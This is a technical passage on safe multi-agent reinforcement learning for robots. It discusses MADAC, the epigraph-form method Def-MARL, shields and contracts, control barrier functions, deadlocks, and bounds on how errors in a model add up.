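For a team that starts inside the region, this mistake reduces reward but not safety, as long as the model is exact. Suppose each step at A earns 1, each step at B earns 8, pushing and rolling earn nothing, and the discount factor is 1/2. Robots that stay at A forever earn a discounted total of 2. Robots that go down to B earn nothing for two steps and then 8 at every step, for a discounted total of 4. If the ramp is excluded, they stay at A and earn half of what is safely possible. Raising the reward at B can make this fraction arbitrarily small.

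The mistake can lead to a safety violation if a run starts outside the region. For example, if someone else has already pushed the trolley onto the ramp, the robots follow their safety policies, let go and crash, although they could have stopped the trolley.

Once the team is in an excluded state, no agent can keep the team safe by changing only its own policy. If one could, it could have raised the safety value there, and the search would not have stopped. Restricting the agents to permitted actions therefore rules out no safe improvement by a single agent, but it can rule out an improvement that requires several agents to change their policies together.

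A central controller would avoid both kinds of loss. On the ramp, it would compare all four joint actions and find the safe one. In general, it could compute the largest controlled invariant set, remove every joint action that leads out of it, and use value iteration to find the best policy that uses only the remaining actions. That policy never needs to randomise, so, unlike the two inspecting robots, a team that sees the full state gains nothing from a shared random signal. The remaining obstacle is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

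### From exact values to neural networks

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, a known and deterministic environment, and exact values. The first version of Li and Azizan's paper stated that the results also extend to compact spaces, including many continuous ones. The current version drops this claim and limits all its theoretical results to the finite case.

It does sketch an extension to random environments, where the safety value becomes the worst value over every possible sequence of states, however unlikely. Even a one-in-a-million chance of the brakes failing at each use would make the ramp unsafe under every joint policy. If every state carried some such risk, no region would be safe, and the algorithm would optimize only for less negative safety values, not for reward.

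For robots with continuous movements, Li and Azizan offer a deep-learning version, Multi-Agent Dual Actor-Critic (MADAC). Each agent still has two policies and the agents still update in turn, but neural networks estimate the values from sampled experience. An agent with continuous actions can't list the permitted ones, so MADAC replaces the strict restriction with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises when the estimated safety values are negative on average and falls when they are positive. The average over many states can be positive even if the action in one of them is dangerous. Li and Azizan say MADAC does not in general inherit the strict convergence guarantees.

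The choice of discounting makes errors more likely to matter. The exact safety value of every safe state is 0, the highest possible value, and doomed states fall below it. A network that estimates −0.001 for a safe state would exclude it, and one that estimates +0.001 for a doomed state would let the robots enter it. Li and Azizan mention other ways of discounting that their method could use. The common one adds a term (1 − ρ)m(x), which leaves more room for error because it gives a positive value to states with a lasting positive margin.

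### Tests on six robot tasks

The tests use three simulated robots. On the half-cheetah and the two-legged walker, two or three agents share control of six joints. On the ant, two or four agents share control of eight joints. On all three, the agents earn reward for moving the robot forward quickly.

Each robot has its own safety conditions. The half-cheetah must keep its torso nearly level and its speed at or below 2.5. The walker must stay upright and keep its speed at or below 1.5. The ant must not fall, flip over or hit the zigzag walls beside it.

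Across five random seeds, MADAC earned much higher rewards and generally had fewer violations than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the penalty-based variant from the same paper. On the half-cheetah, MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC, but it violated the constraints more often on the walker and the ant. MACPO struggled to reach zero violations even on the half-cheetah, the simplest robot. It had fewer violations early in training, because the other two quickly learned to run too fast and only later to slow down.

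Gu and colleagues had found that MACPO quickly brought its costs to zero or close to it. The two sets of tests differ in what they asked of it:

| | Gu and colleagues | Li and Azizan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirement | expected total cost within a limit | condition holds in every state |
| Half-cheetah | keep away from moving bombs | limits on speed and torso angle |
| Ant | keep 1.8 metres from the corridor walls and don't fall | don't hit zigzag walls, fall or flip over |

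A limit on speed conflicts with a reward for speed at nearly every step, so the half-cheetah can't just learn to avoid an occasional hazard. Li and Azizan ran MACPO with the settings its developers had tuned. Every method used the same settings for all robots, apart from one adjustment to the multipliers on the walker. MACPO might have done better with settings chosen for the new constraints.

Some of MADAC's lead in reward over the safe methods MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian may also come from HASAC, the unconstrained algorithm it builds on. HASAC learns repeatedly from stored experience, while the two safe methods learn only from fresh runs. On the ant, MADAC earned about as much as HASAC and substantially more than HAPPO, an unconstrained algorithm that also relies on fresh runs. The comparison doesn't separate HASAC's contribution from the effect of giving each agent two policies.

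### Turning the task into a budget

Another group of methods aims for zero violations by rewriting the problem. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) first explains why ordinary penalties fail. If the limit on total violations is zero, the penalty weight rises after every violation but never falls, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations. As the weight grows, each violation causes a larger change to the policy, and training becomes unstable. The multiplier in MADAC would have the same problem if its safety values were exact, since they would never be positive. It can fall only because the networks sometimes overestimate those values.

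Their alternative is the *epigraph form*, named after the set of points on or above a function's graph. They measure performance by a *task cost*, which is the negative of the reward, so lower is better. Let J(π) be the total task cost of a joint policy π, and let h(π) be its worst violation at any step, which is zero or negative if the policy is always safe. The problem is now to find the smallest budget z for which some policy is both safe and within budget:

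the smallest z such that min over π of max{ h(π), J(π) − z } ≤ 0

For a given budget, the inner problem is to find the policy with the lowest score, where the score is whichever is worse, the violation or the overspending. Suppose there are only three policies:

| Policy | Worst violation h | Task cost J | Score at z = 3 | Score at z = 6 | Score at z = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
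| Medium | −0.5 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Slow | −1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | −1 |

With a budget of 3, the fast policy has the lowest score, but that score is positive because the policy is unsafe. With a budget of 12, the slow policy has the lowest score because the budget is large enough that cost doesn't matter. The smallest budget with a score of zero or less is 6, which gives the medium policy, the safe policy with the lowest cost. No weight multiplies the violation, so the size of the policy updates doesn't grow with z.

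Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Def-MARL, trains one set of policies on many random budgets at once. Each policy takes the remaining budget as an input, and each step's budget is the previous one minus what the team used. During execution, each agent searches for the smallest budget at which its own predicted worst violation is acceptable, and the team then uses the largest of these.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this local search gives the same answer as a central one if no two budgets lead to the same task cost. The proof also requires connected agents to exchange their budgets. In the experiments the agents didn't do this, and the results were about as good.

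The epigraph form has the same solution as the original problem, so its target is the best safe policy rather than just any equilibrium. But the equivalence doesn't make that policy easier to find. On the ramp, two robots that never brake cause a violation of 1. If each independently brakes one time in ten, the average violation rises to about 1.17 (counting a safe stop as zero), because tipping over becomes much more likely than stopping. The average falls below 1 only when both brake more than two thirds of the time. A program that learns by small changes could therefore get stuck at the same bad policy as before.

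Zhang and colleagues report an experiment in which Def-MARL found the global optimum. Three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals, and all of them succeeded. With the rival methods, small penalties left one agent behind and large penalties made the agents ignore the goals. The result is evidence about this task only, since the proofs don't cover the neural networks' training. The paper lists that gap among its limitations, along with noise, disturbances and communication delays.

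### How often the trained agents were safe

Zhang and colleagues define the safety rate as the share of agents that stay safe throughout a run. In simulation, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious methods they compared it with and had much lower task costs, using the same settings for every task. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested the trained policies from 32 starting positions. They left out MACPO because earlier work had found it similar to MAPPO-Lagrangian but much slower to train, so their results can't resolve the disagreement about it.

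| Test of Def-MARL | Result |
|---|---|
| Six simulated tasks with three agents | 97.9% to 99.0% of agents safe |
| Trained with 8 agents, run with 32 | 99.8% of agents safe |
| Trained with 8 agents, run with 512 | 99.5% of agents safe |
| Three real drones in a corridor, 16 flights | all safe and successful |
| Seven real drones in the same corridor, 9 flights | all safe and successful |
| Two real drones watching a third, 16 flights | all safe |

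These rates are high, but the simulated ones fall short of the method's goal of zero violations. With three agents, a rate of 97.9% means that up to 6% of runs could include an unsafe agent. With 512 agents, a rate of 99.5% means an average of two to three unsafe agents per run.

A safety margin helps with prediction errors. In a task where three agents form a line, the agents were safe 93.4% of the time when they accepted any budget with a predicted violation of zero or less. When they required a prediction of −0.5 or less, they were safe 100% of the time, but the task cost rose by about a quarter, from 0.102 to 0.127. The networks had learned to predict at least 0.5 for violations and at most −0.5 for safe runs, so −0.5 was the strictest threshold their predictions could be expected to meet.

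For the drone trials, Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with *model predictive control*, a standard method that repeatedly plans a short way ahead using a model of the drones. In the corridor task, a central planner never succeeded because it got stuck in another local optimum, sending only the drone closest to the goals and leaving the others behind. When the researchers assigned each drone a goal, the planner succeeded in 87.5% of flights. With the same help, a version in which each drone planned for itself succeeded in 62.5%. Each drone planned as if the others would keep their current velocity, and when they didn't, the drones sometimes came too close to each other.

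In the other task, two drones had to keep a moving target in view without getting too close to it. Def-MARL lost sight of the target for 85.5 time steps on average, compared with 206 for the central planner and 251 for the separate planners. Neither Def-MARL nor the central planner had any unsafe flights, so Def-MARL's advantage over the central planner was in performance. The separate planners were safe in only 43.75% of flights.

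Sixteen flights are too few to establish that failures are rare. Even if one flight in six were unsafe, sixteen independent flights would all be safe about 5% of the time.

### Later uses of the epigraph form

*Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that act at irregular moments in continuous time. A hard safety constraint makes the best achievable task cost jump at the edge of the safe region, and neural networks approximate such jumps poorly. Adding the budget as an extra variable gives the networks a continuous function to learn. Wang and colleagues prove that this function determines the best safe task cost exactly and that it is the only solution, in a suitable technical sense, of a differential equation. The proofs assume that the motion is deterministic and that its laws don't change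 abruptly.

With their program, the agents also don't need to search for a budget when they run. During training, the program computes a budget from the current predictions of violations and task costs instead of drawing one at random. Neither the policies nor the networks that make these predictions take the budget as an input. If the predicted worst violation is acceptable, the smallest sufficient budget is the predicted task cost. If it isn't, no budget is sufficient, and the program can only use a value from a range set in advance. In simulated tasks, the method trained more stably and performed better than earlier safe methods.

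*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) also uses the epigraph form, for a surgeon and a robot that share control of an instrument. It estimates safety separately for each of them and aims for a predicted violation of −0.05, which leaves a small margin. But each prediction is the worst violation in a run, averaged over possible runs, so even an exact prediction below zero would not rule out a violation in a particular operation. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) applies the form to connected vehicles and acknowledges that the theoretically optimal budget is hard to obtain in practice.

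The epigraph form isn't always used for safety. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses it to let agents explore without lowering the team's total reward. That constraint applies to a whole run rather than to each step.

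## Can safety be guaranteed separately from performance?

Most of the programs in the last section learn to be safe and to earn reward in the same training process, so a badly trained network can cause a crash. Another design uses one component to block unsafe actions and a second to pursue reward with the actions that remain. If the blocking component is correct, the team is safe from the first step of training, even while the second still chooses at random.

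Engineers usually call the blocking component a *shield* if they compute it from a finite model, and a *safety filter* if it works directly on the original system, which often has continuous positions and speeds. Both are better suited to constraints that must hold at every step than to limits on long-run averages. For the two inspecting robots, the constraint applies to how often they visit each site over the long run. No single visit is unsafe, so there is no action to block.

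### How a shield works

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from single agents to teams. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual construction:

1. The designer writes a simplified model that covers only what matters for safety. To prevent collisions on a grid, Melcer and colleagues recorded the robots' positions relative to each other and left out walls and rewards.
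2. The designer writes the safety rule as a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the history step by step and enters a "violated" state for good if the rule fails.
3. A program treats the task as a game between the team and its environment. It discards every state that violates the rule, then every state in which all joint actions could lead to a discarded state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The allowed joint actions are those that are certain to stay within the remaining states.
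4. While the agents run, the shield checks each joint action they propose. If the action is forbidden, the shield substitutes an allowed one, and during training the agents also receive a penalty. Alternatively, the shield can give the agents the allowed actions in advance, so that they never propose any others.

The remaining states form a controlled invariant set. Because the program checks joint actions, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even for two robots on a grid, Melcer and colleagues' first shield had 71,130 states before they removed duplicates and unreachable ones. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues reduce the computation with *factored* shields, each of which covers only part of the state space. Agents switch shields when they move from one part to another.

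### Two robots at a one-lane corridor

Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a corridor that has room for only one. Each can wait or enter, and they collide if both enter.

| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 enters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | safe | safe |
| Robot 1 enters | safe | collision |

A joint shield allows three of the four joint actions, but it needs both robots' proposed actions before either robot moves. Robots that can't communicate need separate shields, each with its own list of allowed actions, and every combination of actions from the two lists must be safe. If both lists included "enter", the robots could collide, so at least one list must contain only "wait". Separate shields can therefore allow at most two joint actions. A stricter rule, which allows an action only if it is safe whatever the other robot does, makes both robots wait.

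*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same pattern of safe and unsafe actions to show how a team can lose its best safe action. Suppose robot 1 carries an urgent load, so sending it first is worth 3, sending robot 2 first is worth 1, and waiting is worth nothing. The team can earn 3 with the joint shield, but only 1 with separate shields that make robot 1 wait. Under the strictest rule, it earns nothing.

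Melcer and colleagues' algorithm builds the separate lists from a joint shield. It starts with one safe joint action and tries to add each robot's other actions one at a time, keeping an action only if every new combination is safe. If it starts with both robots waiting and tries "enter" for robot 1 first, it adds that action and must then reject "enter" for robot 2, so the order in which it tries the actions determines which robot gets the right of way.

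Each robot must also be able to keep track of the shield's internal state without seeing what the others did. Melcer and colleagues give the example of agents that each control a valve and see only the flow of water. If no water flows from another agent's valve, the valve may be closed, or it may be open with no flow by chance. The algorithm rejects any action that would leave an agent unable to tell which state the shield is in.

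Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce the same safety rule as the joint shield, but they do not prove a limit on how many safe joint actions the split loses. On the grid, where two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, the joint shield allowed 23.30 on average and the separate shields allowed 22.07. The separate shields are stricter mainly when the robots are close together. The averages understate the effect in places like the corridor because they include states in which the robots are too far apart to collide.

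In tests on four maps, agents had no collisions with either a joint shield or separate shields, while unshielded agents had up to 12.3 per 100 runs. In a harder task, where agents had momentum and could see only their relative positions, shielded agents had no safety violations and unshielded agents had up to 115.7 per 100 runs. The theorem predicts these zeros if the model is accurate, but it does not cover reward. Agents with separate shields usually earned about as much reward as those with a joint shield. The exceptions were one map, where they earned 80 to 82 points compared with 88 to 89 for the joint shield, and the momentum task, where they earned about 10 points more than with the joint shield.

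These shields rely on all agents observing the same safety information. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis address teams whose members observe different things. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also builds shields for agents with partial views, and its best combinations had no collisions in tests. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, proposes a way to learn a shield without a given model or safety rule, which makes safety depend partly on training again.

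### Promises between agents

A *contract* assigns each agent a promise, and each agent's shield can rely on the promises of the others. One of Adalat and colleagues' test tasks has two "holders" that stand on plates to keep two doors open, and a "runner" that must pass through both to reach a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without promises, the runner's shield has to allow for a holder stepping off its plate, so it never lets the runner enter a doorway. If both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner can go through.

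Before training, a program certifies a contract by checking two conditions:

- The promises together imply the team's safety rule.
- From the start, every agent always has at least one allowed action, and every combination of allowed actions keeps all the promises.

Two agents can each rely on the other's promise without circular reasoning, because the proof works forward in time. All the promises hold at the start, and if they have held up to some step, every allowed combination of actions keeps them for one more step. The earlier *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) avoids circular dependencies by putting the agents in order and letting each rely only on those before it.

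Contracts let the designer compare different lists, but they don't restore all three safe joint actions in the corridor, because each robot still has its own list. One contract makes robot 2 wait and another makes robot 1 wait, so a learning program can try both and keep the one that gives the higher reward. Adalat and colleagues do this with a *bandit* algorithm, which tries each certified contract for several runs and then favours those with the best recent results. Changing the contract can change several agents' rules at once, which isn't possible when agents improve one at a time.

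Adalat and colleagues prove that agents under a certified contract never break the safety rule, and that switching contracts between runs is safe. They also prove that the contracts lose no reward if at least one of them permits a best safe policy. This last theorem shows that the agents are free to follow such a policy, but it doesn't guarantee that they will learn it. The set of contracts may not include one that permits such a policy, and the bandit algorithm has no proof of convergence.

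The tests covered six simulated tasks, each with two or three controlled agents and three random seeds. In three tasks, including the one with the doors, no separate shields could enforce the chosen rule without promises. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields, and came close to the reward earned with a joint shield. Even for such small teams, the search for contracts was large. It covered 12,001 candidates in a task with a line of cars and certified 22. The safety proof also assumes that every agent keeps its promise.

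### Control barrier functions

A robot that can move at any speed has infinitely many actions, so its shield can't list them. Engineers instead use a *control barrier function* b, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At every moment, the robots' movements must satisfy

db/dt ≥ −γb

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The inequality lets b shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. After time t, b is therefore at least b(0)e^(−γt), which never becomes negative if the robots start in the safe region.

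Suppose two robots must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let b be the distance between them minus 1, and let γ be 0.5 per second. When they are 5 metres apart, they may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second. At 3 metres the limit is 1 metre per second, and at 1 metre it is zero. A safety filter keeps the planned speeds if they satisfy the inequality, and otherwise replaces them with the closest speeds that do.

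*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) splits the inequality equally between the robots, so that each can run its own filter. In this example, when the robots are 5 metres apart, each may then approach at no more than 1 metre per second. As in the corridor, separate filters forbid more than necessary. If robot 1 plans to move at 1.5 metres per second and robot 2 at 0.2, their total of 1.7 is safe, but robot 1's filter still slows it to 1.

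For a system that moves in steps, the inequality becomes

b(next) ≥ (1 − a) b(now)

where a is between 0 and 1. Not every measure of safety can satisfy this. Take the car from the last section, which has a speed of 4 and is 5 metres from a wall. If b is the distance to the wall and a is 0.2, the next distance must be at least 4 metres, but even under full braking the car moves 3 metres and has only 2 left. A better choice is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop, because full braking leaves this difference unchanged. For many robots with limited brakes and several neighbours, such a formula is hard to find.

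In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) learn a barrier from data. For a fixed joint policy, they define V(x) as the worst violation that will ever occur if the team starts in state x. The worst violation from the next state onwards can't exceed the worst from the present state onwards, so V never rises as the team moves. They prove that b = −V satisfies the barrier inequality.

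The proof applies to the exact V, but the program estimates V with a neural network. The program also trains the agents' policies to satisfy the estimated inequality instead of filtering their actions, because filtering would require knowing how each action changes the state. Safety and performance are then no longer separate, and the evidence for safety comes from tests. In simulations, nearly 100% of agents stayed safe, and the team performed as well as it did under methods that ignored safety.

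*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) has agents learn which skill to use at a high level and carry it out under barrier constraints at a lower level. The paper describes safety as guaranteed in both training and use, but reports success and safety rates of at least 95% in simulated road networks. If the conditions of the barrier theorem always held, no run would be unsafe. The theorem covers any controller that satisfies the barrier inequality at all times, but it does not ensure that a vehicle with limited braking and several neighbours can always satisfy it.

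### Does blocking unsafe actions reduce the reward?

For a single agent, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Apart from technical requirements, their theorem has three conditions:

- The filter is *perfect*. It always returns a safe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, where an action counts as safe if it is certain to keep the system inside the largest controlled invariant set.
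- Every run starts inside that set.
- The transition probabilities, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards are bounded.

The agent trains with the filter in place, as if it were part of the environment. Every run is then safe, whatever the learning algorithm does. If the learned policy comes within ε of the highest reward possible in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

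Every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so the agent can earn at least as much as the best safe policy. It can't earn more, because the actions it executes are safe whatever it proposes. The filter has to stay in place after training, since the agent may have learned to propose unsafe actions and rely on the filter to replace them.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, with five random seeds. The first simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allows the action only if the car would come safely to a stop. It had no safety violations in either of two tasks. The second uses a neural network to estimate safety. It had some violations, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods used for comparison. With either filter, rewards were at least as high as with those methods. The theorem does not cover these results, because neither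 filter is perfect, so they are additional evidence. The first filter can reject a safe action if its fallback is poor, and the second can reject safe actions or allow unsafe ones.

The theorem extends to a team if one central filter sees the full state and every proposed action, because the team then acts like a single agent. In the corridor, separate filters can't guarantee safety without changing some safe actions. To leave every safe action unchanged, each filter would have to let its robot enter when the other waits. Since neither filter sees the other robot's proposal, both would also let their robots enter at the same time. Separate learners break another condition, because the transition probabilities each robot faces change as the other learns.

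Even with a perfect central filter, agents that improve one at a time can get stuck on a joint policy that isn't the best one. Suppose the filter makes both robots wait whenever both propose to enter. If robot 1 always waits and robot 2 always enters, the reward is 1. If robot 1 also proposed to enter, or if robot 2 waited, the reward would be zero. Neither robot can increase the reward by changing only its own action, although sending robot 1 first would give a reward of 3.

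This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns policies nearly optimal in the filtered environment. But it shows that the replacement action matters more for a team than for a single agent. If the filter instead sent robot 1 through whenever both robots proposed to enter, robot 1 could raise the reward from 1 to 3 by proposing to enter.

An imperfect filter may let unsafe actions through or block safe ones. If its only error is blocking safe actions, the team remains safe, but the theorem's argument guarantees at most the best reward the filter permits. Under the strictest rule for the corridor, for example, both robots wait forever and earn no reward.

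### Safety and liveness

Robots that never move satisfy many safety rules. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, explain this problem with a distinction that Leslie Lamport had drawn informally in 1977. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable moment and cannot be repaired later. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and this must remain possible whatever has happened so far. In the corridor, "the robots are never both inside" is a safety property and "each robot eventually gets through" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of a run combines a safety property and a liveness property.

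A shield intervenes when an action could make a violation unavoidable. No finite delay violates a liveness property, so delay alone never triggers the shield. Even if the robots have waited for an hour, they could still get through later. But if each robot has to get through within 60 seconds, the rule fails at an identifiable moment, which makes it a safety property. A shield can enforce this deadline if the model includes a clock and the robots are able to meet it.

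In a *deadlock*, agents block one another and none can continue. Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property because a deadlock is a bad event that happens at a definite time. They classify freedom from *starvation*, where an agent keeps missing its turn, as a liveness property. A shield can therefore prevent deadlocks if its model represents them. In Adalat and colleagues' railway task, two trains share a single track, and the safety rule is that neither ever becomes deadlocked. Trains that never set off would also satisfy this rule, so the reward is still needed to make them move.

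Melcer and colleagues use "deadlock-free" in a weaker sense. Their shields always leave the agents at least one allowed joint action, but that action may be for everyone to wait.

### When filtered robots block one another

Grover and colleagues prove that barrier functions can cause deadlocks. Two robots face each other, and each has to reach a goal behind the other. Both plan to drive straight ahead, and their filters slow them down as they approach. In the earlier example, if both robots keep trying to drive faster than their filters allow, the distance between them t seconds after they are 5 metres apart is

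1 + 4e^(−0.5t)

After 10 seconds, the robots are less than 3 centimetres from the minimum distance and have almost stopped. Making one robot's controller more aggressive doesn't help, because neither the plan nor the filter steers them sideways.

Grover and colleagues prove a similar result for three robots that start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and head through its centre. In their experiment, three real robots got stuck and someone had to free them by hand. The barrier inequality holds throughout such a deadlock. Collision avoidance is a strict requirement in the filter and progress is only a preference, so collision avoidance takes priority when the two conflict. Small random movements can free the robots, but they may then block one another again. Grover and colleagues also designed controllers that provably get robots out of deadlock, and demonstrated them with two and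 three robots.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter of this kind can be short-sighted because it makes only the smallest immediate change to the plan. Unlike a fixed plan, an agent that trains with its filter in place, as in Oh and colleagues' method, can learn to take an early detour because blocked runs earn less.

Designers can also prevent deadlocks by deciding who should give way. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) does this for robots whose corridors cross. A central controller balances each robot's planned acceleration against preferences about which robot in each pair should yield. Deadlock is provably impossible if every robot's own plan is to accelerate from a standstill and at least one robot has priority over all the others. When all the robots have stopped, the barrier inequality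 doesn't restrict their acceleration, so the robot with priority starts to move. The controller can violate the inequality by a limited amount, and an enlarged safety margin compensates for this.

In simulations with two robots, reversing the preferences reversed the order in which they crossed. When the favoured robot broke down 10 metres before the crossing, the other crossed first. If the favoured robot breaks down inside the crossing, the other stops at the edge, where it is safe but can't continue.

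Rostomyan and colleagues define deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped before any has cleared the crossing. Ruling out deadlock doesn't ensure that every robot gets through, because a low-priority robot at a busy crossing could wait forever behind a stream of higher-priority ones. Rotating the priority would help, but a robot that failed to use its turn could still hold up the rest.

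## What does the guarantee say when the model is wrong?

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that the environment model is correct. In practice, floors can be more slippery than in the simulator, sensors can fail, and designers can overlook hazards. Whether a policy stays safe then depends on which part of the model is wrong and on the policy's *safety margin*, the distance between its cost or safety score and the limit.

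### How much error the two robots can tolerate

The model of the two inspecting robots assumes that an inspection succeeds whenever both are at the same site. Suppose a fraction f of the inspections at site A actually fails, perhaps because the lamp flickers. A's real score is then 2pq(1 − f), which stays at or above the floor of 1/8 only if

f ≤ 1 − 1/(16pq)

| Policy | Modelled reward | A's modelled score | Failures at A that the policy tolerates |
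|---|---|---|---|
| Best product policy, (1/4, 1/4) | 1.25 | 0.125 | none |
| Log barrier, (0.255, 0.255) | 1.24 | 0.130 | up to 4% |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 1.16 | 0.18 | up to 30% |
| Centre of the lens, (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0.5 | up to 75% |
| Tip of the lens, (0.933, 0.067) | 0.25 | 0.125 | none |
| Shared fair coin | 2 | 1 | up to 87.5% |

At the best product policy, which Chen and colleagues identified, A's score is exactly at its floor, so any failure makes the policy unsafe. The robots can tolerate some failures if they go to A more often. Moving to (0.3, 0.3) lowers the modelled reward by 0.09 and keeps the policy safe with failures of up to 30%.

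Optimisation uses up the margin. As long as A's score is above its floor, robots that lean towards B can earn more by going to A less often, so an algorithm that maximises reward continues until no margin remains. Settling for an equilibrium doesn't avoid this, because at every equilibrium of the two robots except the centre, at least one score is exactly at its floor. At the tips both scores are, so the tips have the lowest reward and no margin on either score.

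To tolerate a small failure rate f, a designer has to raise A's floor by about f/8. For a small increase, the lost reward is approximately the increase times the Lagrange multiplier, which is 2 at (1/4, 1/4), so the reward falls by about f/4. Tolerating a 4% failure rate lowers the reward by 0.01, which matches the second row of the table.

A shared coin gives both the highest reward and the largest margin. If one robot's list of coin tosses were one step off, the robots would act as if each tossed its own coin, and each site's score would still be 0.5.

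### How small errors add up

A failed inspection affects only one step. A wrong transition probability can do more damage, because an error in the predicted state carries into every later prediction. The *simulation lemma* bounds the total effect. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002) and states it for rewards, but the same argument works for costs.

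For any fixed joint policy, suppose each step costs between 0 and C. Suppose also that, for each state, the absolute differences between the real and modelled probabilities of all next states sum to at most e. Let D be the largest difference, over all starting states, between the real and predicted expected total cost.

1. The expected total cost from a state is the cost now plus γ times the expected total cost from the next state. The cost now is the same in the model and in reality, so the whole difference comes from the next state onwards.
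2. A total absolute difference of e means that the model puts a probability of at most e/2 on the wrong next states. (The sum counts this probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.) Total costs lie between 0 and C/(1−γ), so this mistake changes the expected cost by at most eC / (2(1−γ)).
3. From the next state onwards, the prediction is again wrong by at most D. Therefore

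D ≤ γ ( eC / (2(1−γ)) + D )

4. Solving for D gives

D ≤ γeC / (2(1−γ)²)

With γ = 0.99, e = 0.001 and C = 1, the bound is 4.95, and the highest possible total cost is 100. If the limit is 10, a designer who relies on the lemma has to keep the predicted cost at or below 5.05. If the limit is 1, the lemma can't guarantee that the true cost stays within it, even when the predicted cost is zero.

Small errors in the costs matter less than small errors in the transitions. If each step's cost is also wrong by up to 0.001, the bound rises by 0.001/(1−γ), or only 0.1. Errors in transitions count in proportion to the square of 1/(1−γ), which measures how far ahead the agents look. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same comparison.

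The bound of 4.95 is close to the true worst case. Lobel and Parr lower it to 4.72 by accounting for the probability already misallocated at earlier steps, and they give a two-state example that reaches the lower bound exactly. In a version of that example with costs, the model predicts that the team will stay in a harmless state forever. In reality, the team has a 1 in 2,000 chance at each step of moving to a second state, where it incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on. The predicted cost is 0, and the real cost is 4.72.

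The two bounds differ much more when errors are large. With e = 0.1, the original lemma gives 495, which is useless on a scale of 100, while the tighter bound gives 83. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result to argue that further progress must come from training simulators differently, since a sharper analysis can't help.

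Errors in the model also weaken the claim that no agent can improve alone. Lobel and Parr note that a policy that is optimal in the model falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the prediction error. By the same argument, an agent in an unconstrained equilibrium can gain at most twice the error by changing its policy alone. The argument does not hold with safety limits, because a change that is unsafe in the model may be safe in reality, and the agent can gain more from it than twice the error in the predicted rewards.

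A single unmodelled transition can violate a constraint that must hold at every step. Li and Azizan define their controlled invariant sets for a deterministic model, which doesn't allow for such transitions. The car that is 6 metres from a wall at a speed of 4 has just enough room to stop. If the brakes don't grip for one step, it moves 4 metres instead of 3, which leaves it 2 metres from the wall when it needs 6 to stop.

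The same small error can therefore be tolerable when the constraint limits average cost but unacceptable when it must hold at every step. In the two-state example, the expected cost rises by less than 5% of the scale, but the team has a 39% chance of entering the bad state within 1,000 steps.

### Four ways for a model to be wrong

A larger margin helps with some errors and not with others.

| What is wrong | Example with the two robots | Does a larger margin help? |
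|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Inspections at A fail more often than the model assumes | Yes, if it covers the error |
| States absent from the data | A door that was open during every test is now locked | Not reliably, because nobody knows the size of the error |
| Hazards missing from the costs | The platform at A can't safely carry both robots | No, and it can make things worse |
| The limit itself | The floor should have been 0.15, not 0.125 | Yes, if it covers the difference |

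The second problem is a form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the data and those the agents meet later. A model fitted to data is usually most accurate where data are plentiful. The 2022 survey describes a version of the simulation lemma that measures the model's error on the training data. The bound then has an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data.

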